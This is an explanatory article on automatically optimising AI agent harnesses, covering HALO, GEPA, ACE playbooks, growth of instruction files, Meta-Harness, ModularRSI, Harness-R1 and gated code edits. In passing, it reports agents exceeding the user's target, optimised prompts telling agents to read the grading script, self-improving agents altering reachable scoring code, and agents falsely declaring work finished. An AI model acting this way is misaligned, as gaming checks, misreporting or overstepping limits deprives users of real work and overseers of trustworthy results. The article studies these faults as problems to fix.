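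The ranking comes from HALO, an open-source tool that reads traces and recommends harness changes. It uses a *recursive language model*, which keeps the traces in a programming environment, examines them piece by piece and calls further models on the parts. According to context-labs' code repository for HALO, general coding agents often fixated on an error in one or a few traces and missed problems in the harness as a whole.

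In the notebook, HALO receives the five traces, both kinds of feedback, the tests and their results, and the current harness configuration. Under its prompt, it must treat human feedback as "first-class evidence" and decide whether each problem arises because the harness lacks a requirement, the agent is ignoring an existing one, or the software has a defect. It then fills in a table with each recommendation's rank, impact, confidence, implementation effort, evidence and validation. The prompt contains no definition of impact or rule for weighing it against effort, so the ranking depends on the model's overall judgement.

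After about seven minutes, HALO put these changes at the top:

1. Add a store of established facts and a checklist covering revenue, cash, customer concentration, security certification and unsupported figures.
2. Make the validation tools check the files the agent actually produces.
3. Add the five generated tests to the permanent test suite.

All of these would score zero under the formula for expected repairs, because the tests recorded no failures. HALO could still rank them using human feedback and the traces. It called the feedback the strongest evidence of gaps in the agent's financial knowledge, and the traces showed the agent correcting its files after the validation tools had passed them. The notebook's code supports the second recommendation, because one validation tool marks a claim as "supported" if the cited file exists, without checking whether the file's contents support the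 claim.

The top recommendation is more doubtful. A rule to prefer finance records over board presentations could help with any company, but stored facts about this company would mostly help the agent pass these five tests. The feedback can also be wrong. One simulated comment is a request for the agent to report "rising burn", meaning the company is spending its cash faster, but the files contain only one burn figure, $2.9 million a month.

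HALO writes its full report to a file, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can then implement the recommended changes automatically or with human approval. The notebook ends at this handoff, so it does not measure whether the changes improve the analyst or whether another order would have been better. The benchmark results from context-labs do not test the ranking separately either. On AppWorld, HALO's feedback raised two models' best test scores by 10.7 points each, but those gains came from the whole loop.

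Users can also get a different ranking from the same traces by changing the analysis prompt. *Optimize an agent end to end*, a guide from the company behind HALO, says that reports rank findings by impact and suggests scheduling several analyses with different prompts. One might look for rising costs every day and another for reliability problems every week.

### Failures that never reach the ranking

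A pattern with a count of zero has a *V* of zero, whatever its weight. For example, if the refund agent is rude to customers but the shop's evaluator checks only payment records, rudeness produces no failed runs, however much the shop cares about it. Crowder describes developers starting their review with traces that have negative scores, which is efficient but skips any fault that the scoring missed.

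In a small example from the notebook, the agent says in its summary of the first run that the board's revenue figure is higher than the finance department's because the board included two extra items. Those items total $3.9 million, but the gap is $6.1 million, so $2.2 million remains unexplained. The tests scored only the agent's final message, not the summary file. The parts of HALO's report shown in the notebook do not mention the discrepancy.

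One remedy is to look for patterns in successful runs as well as failed ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reviewing apparent successes in which the agent skipped verification. HALO's makers found that traces from their own sales agent had marked failed database queries as "ok". *Taxi* (2026) describes five production cases in which grouping the agents' steps exposed faults that the outcome labels did not show. In one, agents repeatedly tried to use a tool that wasn't installed, gave up and often completed the task another way. In another, an agent investigated beyond the target the user had set.

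Grouping can show that agents keep doing something, but someone still has to decide whether it is a fault. For example, going beyond the original target might be useful in some tasks but breach the instructions in others. An optimiser that ranks only failed runs will not address such behaviour until the shop adds a rule or a reviewer that can tell the difference.

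## Rewriting prompts and stored instructions

Once the refund shop has picked a failure pattern, the cheapest repair is usually a change to the text the agent reads. That text may be the main prompt, a tool's description, or an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. The proposer has to turn an account of what went wrong on old tickets into words that will help on new ones. For the runs in which the agent announced refunds that the payment software had rejected, it might write any of these rules:

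- For order 1182, include the kettle's item number.
- Be careful when you issue refunds.
- If the refund tool returns an error, correct the request and try again. Do not tell the customer that the money is on its way until the payment record shows it.

The kettle rule will never apply again, and an instruction to be careful gives the agent no specific action to take. The longest rule would also work for toasters, because it describes a situation the agent can recognise and how to handle it.

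Optimisers often write bad edits. *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) examined 150 harnesses from real optimisation runs and judged 44.8% to 48.2% of the update steps harmful, based on reviewing the edits rather than measuring lost performance. In one case, the optimiser rewrote a customer support agent's prompt so that the agent would skip the greeting and start by calling a text-matching tool. The agent made 14 pointless calls and failed. When three models predicted whether their own edits would help or hurt, they averaged between 33% and 55% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing, so an optimiser has to run an edit to find out whether it works.

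### How GEPA evolves a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, makes many small rewrites and tests each one. It treats an agent as a set of modules, each a model call with its own prompt. Agrawal and colleagues split the training tasks into feedback tasks, whose traces the proposer reads, and selection tasks, which supply only scores. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Score the original prompts on every selection task and put them in a pool of candidates.
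2. Pick a candidate from the pool and one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the candidate on a small batch of feedback tasks. Record the traces, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as compiler errors.
4. Have a model read these records next to the module's prompt, explain in words what led to the successes and failures, and write a new prompt.
5. Run the edited candidate on the same batch, and discard it if the average score has not improved.
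6. Otherwise, score it on every selection task and add it to the pool. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average on the selection tasks.

In one system that answers questions by searching twice, the prompt for the second search began as a single line asking for a query. GEPA expanded it to a page of guidance on finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the agent should search for the region.

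The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to how it picks a candidate in step 2. Suppose the refund shop has four candidate prompts and four selection tickets, and each prompt's score on a ticket is the share of five checks it passes (the numbers are invented).

| Candidate prompt | Broken kettle | Late parcel | Missing lamp | Order in euros | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.40 |
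| Item-number rule | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.65 |
| Item-number rule, reworded | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.55 |
| Currency rule | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

GEPA keeps every candidate that has the top score on at least one task, then removes any that another candidate matches or beats on every task. The reworded item-number rule ties for the top score on the missing-lamp ticket, but GEPA removes it because the first version is at least as good on every ticket. The remaining item-number rule leads on three tickets and the currency rule on one, so GEPA picks the item-number rule as a parent 75% of the time and the currency rule 25% of the time. An optimiser that kept the two prompts with the highest average scores would keep both versions of the item-number rule and lose the only prompt that can handle euros.

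The currency prompt is a useful starting point, though too weak to be the final answer. A later rewrite might add the item-number lesson to it and produce a prompt that handles all four tickets. However, GEPA scores each candidate only once per selection task, so one lucky run can keep a poor prompt in the pool.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule separately on four tasks. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

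### Comparisons with training and earlier optimisers

The main comparison, from July 2025, used Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, had 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The comparison also included MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that searches for a combination of instructions and worked examples.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
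|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |

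Nearly all of GEPA's average lead over GRPO came from HotpotQA and HoVer. Both tasks require the agent to search well, which it can learn from a page of advice. GRPO did clearly better on competition mathematics, where Kim and colleagues also found that harness edits alone did little.

On GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger commercial model, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points, which means many of their lessons were about the tasks rather than one model's quirks.

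GEPA uses most of its runs to score candidates, and later versions have reduced this scoring. The variants in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) used 20 full rounds of scoring, compared with GEPA's 30, and between them had the best result in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

### What later tests found

Later comparisons have been less favourable. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three optimisers, GEPA and two that store lessons, with three small models on five kinds of task. For each of the 15 pairings of model and task, it compared the best optimiser with the better of two simple alternatives: asking the model to work step by step, or showing it three successful runs. The optimiser was significantly better in five pairings, none of them with Qwen3 8B. On HotpotQA with that model, GEPA lowered the score by 1.5 points, whereas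 the original GEPA paper had reported a gain of 20. The difference suggests that the gains depend heavily on the set-up. It is not a failed replication, because the two experiments started from different prompts and scores.

One of the five wins also had little to do with optimisation. On IFBench with the Gemma 4 model, GEPA's final prompt scored 6.9 points above the step-by-step prompt but 1.2 points below the prompt GEPA started from.

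Some of the other gains came from formatting. HotpotQA's evaluator accepts only an exact match, so Ministral 3, another of the small models, scored zero when it put the right answer inside a long sentence. The optimisers added instructions to answer briefly. On mathematics, Gemma 4 often failed to put its final answer in the required box, and optimised prompts largely fixed that. When the researchers used a model to extract the answers before scoring, the optimisers' gains shrank substantially. An edit that gets the answer into the box would be useful to a program that reads the box, but almost useless to a student who wants the right answer.

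The optimisers also did worse on tasks where the failures were more varied (correlation −0.5). They did best on MiddleMatch, where every question asks for the name between two others in a list. After many rounds, the stored lessons were about as varied as at the start, which suggests that the models were collecting separate fixes without finding the principle behind them.

A poor starting prompt also leaves more room for improvement. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) notes that the gains reported for several prompt optimisers are particularly large when the initial prompt is weak. A company that has already spent months improving its prompt should probably expect smaller gains than the published figures.

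GEPA can also overfit. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used it to optimise an agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, then tested the agent on ten new tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons named after individual tasks. One lesson was to read the script that would check the agent's work, and it included the exact path where a web page should go. The agent's passes on the original tasks rose from 15 to 17 out of 24 runs. On the new tasks it passed 7 of 20 runs, while the unoptimised agent passed 10.

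These are small numbers, and the researchers work for RELAI, which makes a competing optimiser. The prompt itself is better evidence of overfitting, because it includes the path to one web page, which cannot help with other tasks. A second round of optimisation used all 22 tasks, leaving no new ones to test the prompt on. It raised the pass rate to 72.7%, against 56.8% for the unoptimised agent, and lengthened the prompt to 195 lines.

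### Playbooks that grow by small additions

Another risk of rewriting a whole prompt is that the model may drop old lessons while adding a new one. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. A system called Dynamic Cheatsheet kept notes for its agent and rewrote them at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without notes.

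Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, avoids this by storing lessons as separate entries in a *playbook*. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counters for how often it helped or harmed. The method gives a model three roles:

- The generator attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
- The reflector reads the trace and draws lessons from what worked and what failed.
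- The curator turns those lessons into a few new or revised entries.

Ordinary code then merges these changes into the playbook, so no model rewrites the whole text. A further step removes entries that mean nearly the same thing as another entry. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) includes an example entry from an AppWorld playbook that tells the agent to take identifiers from earlier tool results and never assume them. The entry's helpful counter was at 166 and its harmful counter was at 0.

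In the original experiments with the model DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. On two financial benchmarks, ACE raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 81.9%, and GEPA reached 72.5%.

But ACE depends on good feedback. On AppWorld it reached 57.2% even when the reflector was not given the correct answers, because failed code produces errors the reflector can learn from. FiNER, which involves labelling figures in financial filings, provides no such signal. Without correct answers, ACE's gain there fell from 7.6 points to 0.4, and when the agent updated its playbook during the test, accuracy was 3.4 points below the unassisted model's.

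*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis, found less benefit in a setting where the agent meets each task only once. ACE brought no consistent improvement on Toolathlon, and the thesis's audit showed that a failed score there often did not indicate what the agent should learn. Toolathlon's tasks also differ more from one another than AppWorld's, which share the same apps and interfaces, so a lesson from one is less likely to help with the next.

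The thesis also describes two versions of ACE that give the optimiser its own memory so that it can get better at writing lessons. Neither reliably beat ordinary ACE. In an experiment with a smaller model, a version with memory produced a much larger playbook and performed worse. Although this result comes from a modified ACE, it suggests that a playbook can grow too large to be useful.

*DeepEdu-F* (2026) tested a version of ACE that could add playbook entries but never revise or delete them. Over 1,000 training steps on FiNER, the playbook grew to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and ended at 6.85%. Most of the final failures were answers that the evaluator could not read or that had the wrong number of labels. The agent had apparently stopped following the basic task instructions, which were buried among hundreds of lessons.

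Standard ACE merges near-duplicates, which limits the problem but does not remove bad advice. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* describes a batched version in which no step deletes a lesson, even one that has repeatedly caused harm.

### Why instruction files keep growing

Files that people maintain grow too. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in files from 1,867 public code repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. About two-thirds of the removed instructions disappeared in mass rewrites, which removed at least three-quarters of a file at once. The files then grew again, faster than before.

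Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added each rule. Adding one after a failure takes a minute, but deleting it safely requires knowing which failure it prevents. Suppose two rules in the refund prompt both stop the agent from announcing refunds that haven't been paid. Removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both brings the fault back. Testing every combination of *n* rules would take 2<sup>*n*</sup> trials, or about 550 billion for the median file in the study, which had 39 instructions.

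The paper turns this into a simple model. Let *a* be a rule's age, measured in commits (saved changes to the file). The chance that someone can still recover the reason for the rule is *e*<sup>−*ba*</sup>, where *b* is the rate of forgetting, and *s*(*a*) is the chance that the rule is no longer needed. Someone deletes the rule only if both conditions hold, so the chance of deletion at age *a* is

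$$
h(a)\approx e^{-ba}\,s(a).
$$

This falls so quickly with age that some fraction *S* of all rules is never deleted. If developers add *A* rules per commit, the expected size of the file after *t* commits is roughly

$$
\mathbb{E}\,|D_t|\approx A\,S\,t .
$$

The file therefore keeps growing even if the agent's work never changes. Chakrabarti estimates from the repositories that the chance of recovering a reason halves every 3.1 commits and that *S* is 74.5%. A developer who adds four rules per commit would keep about three of them permanently.

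People deleted old rules less often than new ones, which fits this account better than the idea that rules were simply going out of date, since in that case they should have deleted old ones more often. They also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. This evidence is correlational, and not every file grows. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study in which most rule files for the Cursor code editor never changed after they were created. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), a set of 5 rules grew to 18 in three weeks and then stopped growing, though the project covered only 11 sessions. An automatic loop is more likely to keep growing its files because it is designed to keep editing them.

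Limiting the size of an instruction file may only move the text elsewhere. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) follows one developer's project for 41 days. The main instruction file had reached 3,543 words when the developer capped its size, and it ended at 1,435. But rules moved into other files that the agent loads when needed, and the total rose from 4,921 words to a peak of 17,366. The developer then manually cut the total by 32%, but it immediately began growing again.

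Chakrabarti's remedy is to explain each rule in a comment beside it, which whoever edits the file can read but the agent never sees. In a test with known hidden requirements, a model repeatedly revised a prompt after seeing its failures. After 51 rounds, the prompts without comments had about three times as many instructions as the reference prompt, while those with comments were almost exactly as long as the reference. Both kinds met only 44.0% of the requirements, about half as many as the reference prompt did, so comments controlled the length but did not make the model good at learning the requirements.

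In a shorter test on real user requests, an ACE-style optimiser produced prompts 96% longer than the reference and met 40.9% of the requirements. With comments, the prompts were 15% longer and met 47.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ACE because the agent had to obey every entry, while ACE stores entries as optional advice.

Without comments, the excess length increased with more capable editing models, from 68% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 572% with Claude Opus 5. Chakrabarti warns that even with comments, automatic deletion will remove some rules that are still needed, and recommends keeping a person involved and exempting rules that matter for safety from deletion.

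### Which rules help

Specific instructions seem to help agents more than background information does. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents followed explicit instructions well but gained nothing from general overviews of the code.

A direct rule can also override strong evidence to the contrary. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents had to add to a program whose existing code all followed one convention, although the developers wanted another. Without guidance, the agents used the desired convention in 0 of 60 trials. A code example raised this to 38, and a written rule raised it to 59. The rule worked equally well in the task description and in an instruction file. An agent would probably follow a mistaken rule from a bad diagnosis just as consistently.

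Step-by-step advice has less support. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) compared three sets of instructions for agents: the complete requirements for a task, the requirements plus generic advice about planning and checking, and the requirements plus detailed procedures drawn from past failures. On 31 programs, DeepSeek produced one fewer accepted solution with the procedures than with the requirements alone, and two fewer than with the generic advice. It also hit its spending limit in 23 of the runs with procedures, compared with 14 in each of the other groups. The procedures may have contained good advice that the agent lacked the budget to follow.

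Many optimisers also write prohibitions, such as the playbook entry against assuming identifiers. None of these experiments tested the same lesson as both a prohibition and a set of steps, so they don't show which form works better. A sensible rule for the refund agent could forbid it to promise money that has not been paid and also tell it how to correct the request.

The evidence on whether longer instructions make agents perform worse is mixed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that a coding agent's compliance with one well-placed rule did not detectably depend on the length of the file, the rule's position, or whether the instructions were split across several files. But following one rule in a long file is easier than following all of them, and irrelevant text can greatly reduce accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions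 to a prompt that would make a model fail. A prompt with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model printed the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of its answer. GEPA had searched for harmful text, so ordinary irrelevant text is unlikely to reduce accuracy this much.

The configuration-file study did find that compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session. It recommends repeating important rules during the session and enforcing them with automatic checks. The refund agent might stop following an instruction in its prompt after a long argument with a customer, but a check built into the refund tool would still run on every refund.

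## Rewriting tools and runtime code

Besides prompts, optimisers can rewrite the code that carries out the model's actions. In the refund shop, several parts of that code offer a way to prevent the false promise about the kettle:

| Part of the harness | Possible fault | Possible edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The refund tool's error message does not mention the missing item number | Name the missing field and list the items in the order |
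| Context handling | The harness shortens old tool results and cuts off the error | Always keep error messages in full |
| Control loop | The agent sends the same rejected request twice | Block an exact repeat of a call that has just failed |
| Stop check | The agent closes the ticket although no refund exists | Refuse to close it until the payment record shows the refund |

A working harness can run to tens of thousands of lines, so optimisers often leave the main program alone and attach small pieces of code at fixed points called *hooks*. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) has eight hooks, at the start and end of a task, at the start and end of each step, and before and after each model call and tool call. Code that runs before a tool call may change the input or withhold approval, and code that runs after it may rewrite the result. The hooks at the end of a step or task are read-only,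 so a check that keeps the agent from quitting has to act earlier, for example when the agent calls the tool that closes a ticket. Across 15 pairings of model and benchmark, HarnessX raised scores by 14.5 percentage points on average, and the gains were largest where the agent had started weakest.

### Searching through earlier harnesses

Meta-Harness leaves most decisions about the search to its proposer, a coding agent. Lee and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code and gave it a folder containing the source code, scores and raw traces of every harness tried so far. In each round, the proposer searches the folder with terminal commands, works out what went wrong and writes new harnesses. A quick test discards any that do not run. Separate code evaluates the rest and adds their results to the folder. A typical search covers about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

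One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, far more than a model can read at once, so the proposer has to choose what to open. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it read a median of 82 files per round, with roughly equal numbers of traces and code files.

Lee and colleagues measured how much more raw traces helped than scores and summaries on text classification tasks, such as predicting criminal charges from a case description. The proposer could always read the earlier code and scores.

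| Also available to the proposer | Accuracy of median candidate | Accuracy of best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Model-written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Raw traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median candidate from the search with raw traces beat the best candidate from either of the other searches. Summaries probably help so little because they are written before it is clear which details a later edit will depend on.

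These accuracies come from the tasks used for the search, but the selected harness also beat ACE, the playbook method, on new data. It scored 48.6% on the test cases, compared with 40.9% for ACE, and added less than a quarter as many tokens to the context. On nine other datasets, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2%. The harness lists every possible label, shows one similar past case for each, and puts very similar cases with different labels side by side.

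The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a harness that retrieves worked solutions to similar problems raised the average accuracy of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, but an ordinary keyword search reached 37.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness passed 76.4% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it extends. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it passed 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier harness. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to search for the harness and to test it, so these scores do not show how well it would handle new tasks. They checked the code for task-specific text, but this would catch only the crudest overfitting.

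The log of the Terminal-Bench search shows how the proposer used earlier attempts. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The first two candidates each fixed a plausible bug but also told the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer concluded that this shared instruction had probably lowered the scores by making the agent delete files it still needed, so it tried the bug fixes with the original prompt. That version scored 63.3%, about one run in 90 below the starting harness. Three more changes to the prompt and control loop also lowered the score.

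In the seventh round, the proposer left the existing code unchanged and added about 80 lines that list the available files, programming languages and package managers before the first model call. This saved the agent two to four exploratory steps and produced the best harness the search had found so far.

### Editing one module at a time

The first two candidates in that search were hard to interpret because each changed several things at once. *ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting a terminal agent's harness into five modules: the main loop, tool use, handling of new output, handling of the conversation history, and the test for whether a task is complete. The optimiser makes five copies of the harness and may edit only one module in each.

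For each practice task, the optimiser runs the agent three times, compares the successful and failed runs, and assesses whether a change to that module would plausibly have altered the result. It may conclude that no change would have. It prioritises the changes that the most tasks support. A final round combines the five modules and removes duplicated or conflicting code.

One edit repaired a tool for writing files. When the agent passed it several lines of code, the harness failed to recognise the call and sent it to the command line, which returned "command not found". The agent had to find another way to write the file. The agent still passed the task in all three runs, so someone checking only failed runs would have missed the fault. After the repair, the average number of steps on that task fell from 36 to 25, though other edits may have contributed.

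The table shows results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three runs per task. Every method had the same search budget and the same 120 practice tasks, none of which came from the benchmark.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 47.6% |
| Modules edited separately, then merged | 52.4% |
| All modules edited together | 44.2% |
| Whole harness edited without modules | 46.4% |
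| Meta-Harness | 49.4% |

Editing everything together made the agent worse than leaving it unedited. Shah and Kathrotia give an example of how this can happen. A new output filter may remove the error message that a new completion check depends on, even though each edit might have worked alone.

Editing the modules separately does not remove these conflicts entirely. When tested one at a time, the five modules raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.0 points each, which adds up to 11.6 points, but the merged harness gained only 4.9. Some edits probably fix the same failures or interfere with each other.

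The 95% confidence interval for the merged harness's gain runs from 3.4 to 9.4 points. It accounts for variation between test tasks but not between searches, and a second search might find different edits. The comparison with Meta-Harness is also imperfect, because Wu and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the proposer, whereas Lee and colleagues had used Claude Opus 4.6. Wu and colleagues also tested the last harness that Meta-Harness produced, which may not have been its best.

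### Training a model to write the edits

The proposers in Meta-Harness and ModularRSI are general-purpose models with fixed weights. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, with 9 billion parameters, specifically to edit harnesses, and kept the agent's own model fixed.

The editor reads the failures from a batch of tasks and writes code for up to four hooks: at the start of a task, before the model decides, before its action takes effect, and after the result comes back. The agent then reruns the whole batch with the new code, including the tasks it had already passed. If *R<sub>i</sub>* is the score on task *i* before the edit and *R<sub>i</sub>*′ the score afterwards, the editor's reward for a batch of *n* tasks is

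$$
r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i'-R_i\right).
$$

An edit that raises the number of passes from 1 to 6 out of 10 earns a reward of 0.5, and an edit that breaks more tasks than it fixes earns a negative one. The editor writes eight versions for each batch, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce edits like those that scored above the average of the eight.

With the trained editor, the average success rate of an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B rose from 44.3% to 53.6% across three benchmarks. The rate rose from 31.2% to 42.2% on online shopping, from 40.6% to 53.2% on simulated household tasks, and from 61.0% to 65.3% on database queries. With the best untrained editor, the general-purpose model GLM-5.2, the agent averaged 48.8%.

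In this test, the editor had read failures from the same tasks that determined the final score. Shao and colleagues therefore ran another test, showing the editor only ten failures from each benchmark and scoring its edits on the other 1,270 tasks. The success rate still rose by 8.9 points. Edits from the much larger Qwen3.5-397B lowered it by 4.3 points, while those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro made little difference.

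One of the trained editor's patches dealt with an agent that kept buying suitable products before choosing the required colour or size. The new code blocks "Buy Now" until the agent has selected every required option and the price is within budget. In a batch of ten shopping tasks, complete successes rose from two to five.

Most of the benefit came from the two later hooks. Disabling the code that runs before an action takes effect lowered the score by 3.9 points, and disabling the code that responds to results lowered it by 3.3. The hooks that only add guidance before the model decides contributed less than a point each.

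Code that overrides the model can also lower scores sharply. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the untrained editors, wrote code for the household tasks that forced the agent's next action based on a guess about its progress. When a task involved two objects, the code made the agent put the first one down before it had collected the second. Passes in that batch fell from seven out of ten to zero. Of this editor's 39 valid patches for the household tasks, 21 lowered the score.

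*Turbo Harness* (2026) uses a trained editor to write a different patch for every task. With these patches, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 64.0% of a set of software tasks, compared with 50.7% with a single harness found by Meta-Harness. The 9-billion-parameter editor needed both reinforcement learning and a playbook of strategies from an earlier search. With only one, it did no better than the single harness.

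### Repairs that keep recurring

Optimisers working with different models and benchmarks often arrive at similar repairs. Four are especially common in coding and terminal agents:

- Checks before stopping: the harness refuses to submit a bug fix if the agent has not changed any code.
- Loop breakers: after three identical failed commands, the harness makes the agent try another approach.
- Recovery from empty turns: when a model uses up its reasoning budget without acting, the harness summarises where it stalled and prompts it to continue.
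- Persistent shell state: the agent installs a program in one command-line session, and the harness makes sure the next session can find it.

A check before stopping can be simple. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) reports that agents on SWE-bench often committed their changes before submitting them, which left the evaluator with an empty patch. Adding a step that inspects the patch before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2% with no other change.

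Other checks remind the agent of the task's requirements. In ModularRSI, an agent had to build a video program linked to three libraries. It twice declared the job finished when only one library was linked. The optimiser changed the main loop to repeat the task's acceptance conditions and prompt the agent to test them before finishing. Two rounds later, all three runs passed, although the harness had also changed in other ways by then.

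The repairs an optimiser finds depend partly on the model's habits. In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3.5's harness gained a loop breaker and a check for missing software, while GLM-5's gained guidance on keeping installed tools available between shell sessions. The loop breaker was an instruction to stop exploring and try something different, but an optimiser can often write the same repair as code, and an agent may respond very differently to the two.

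### Written rules, full rewrites and gated edits

Shah and Kathrotia compared written rules with two ways of editing code, using 60 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They used 20 tasks from SymPy, a mathematics library, to develop the harnesses and kept the other 40 for the final test. Half of those 40 came from SymPy and half from Django, a web framework not used during development. Each method started from the same 142-line harness, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had 12 turns per task. Larger Gemini models wrote the edits. They ran the scoring outside the agent's workspace because some self-improving agents have altered scoring code they could reach.

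The first method added written rules to a text file. The second rewrote all four code files at once, with no validation or token limit. The third edited one file at a time and kept an edit only if it passed tests on separate tasks and stayed within a token limit. The table also includes a simple alternative that ran the original harness three times and chose one result without seeing the hidden tests.

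| Method | Search runs | Tasks solved (of 40) | Tokens per task | Django runs ending unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 0 | 2 (5.0%) | 114,800 | 15% |
| Original harness, three attempts | 0 | 2 (5.0%) | 237,600 | 5% |
| Written rules | 24 | 1 (2.5%) | 60,500 | 30% |
| Unrestricted rewrite | 24 | 17 (42.5%) | 451,600 | 5% |
| Gated edits, one file at a time | 100 | 16 (40.0%) | 46,700 | 0% |

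Editing code worked better than adding rules. With the same number of search runs, the unrestricted rewrite solved 17 tasks and the rules solved 1.

The experiment cannot show which way of editing code solves more tasks. With only 40 tasks, 42.5% and 40.0% differ by one task, and the true rate behind either figure could plausibly be anywhere from the high twenties to the mid-fifties. The gated method also used about four times as many search runs, and eight validation tasks that the other methods did not use, so even if it had solved more tasks, editing one file at a time might not have been the reason.

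The difference in token use is much clearer. The rewrite used nearly ten times as many tokens per task as the gated edits, because it raised the turn limit from 12 to 28 and kept recent files and command output in full, so each turn added more text for the model to read on the next. One run used more than 2.8 million tokens.

The gated method accepted three edits and rejected one:

- Context handling (accepted): shorten any output more than two turns old and show the agent how many turns and edits it has made.
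- Tools (accepted): show files in sections, shorten command output, and block the finish command if the patch is empty.
- Control loop (rejected): raise the limit from 12 turns to 18. The agent solved more of the tasks used to write the edit but fewer of the validation tasks, and it exceeded the token limit.
- Stop check (accepted): let the agent finish only if the patch is not empty, the edited Python compiles, and a test has succeeded since the last edit.

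Shah and Kathrotia then ran the finished harnesses with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon. It solved 15 of the 40 tasks with the gated edits, 12 with the rewrite, 6 with the written rules and 4 with the original harness. The difference between 15 and 12 could again be due to chance, but the gated version used less than a quarter as many tokens as the rewrite.

### Why the coded check worked

The first rule in the text file forbade the agent from finishing with an empty or untested patch. The agent still finished with one in 6 of the 20 Django runs, compared with 3 without the rule. The increase could be chance, but the rule did not solve the problem. A written rule can only influence which action the model chooses. If the model calls the finish command anyway, the harness carries it out and the run ends.

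In the gated harness, when the agent calls the finish command, ordinary code inspects the patch before the command takes effect. If the patch is empty, the code refuses the command and the agent has to keep working. The code enforces this rule even when the model fails to apply it. None of the Django runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash ended unverified.

The check lets the agent submit an untested edit only on the last turn, which happened in one run with Gemini 4 Argon. That model may have needed the check less, because none of its Django runs with the original harness ended unverified, even without a written rule.

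Blocking empty patches probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Most runs with the original harness failed because the agent spent all 12 turns rereading large files. The edit to context handling alone raised accuracy fivefold on the 20 development and validation tasks. Shah and Kathrotia did not report test results with each edit removed, so the stop check's contribution is unknown.

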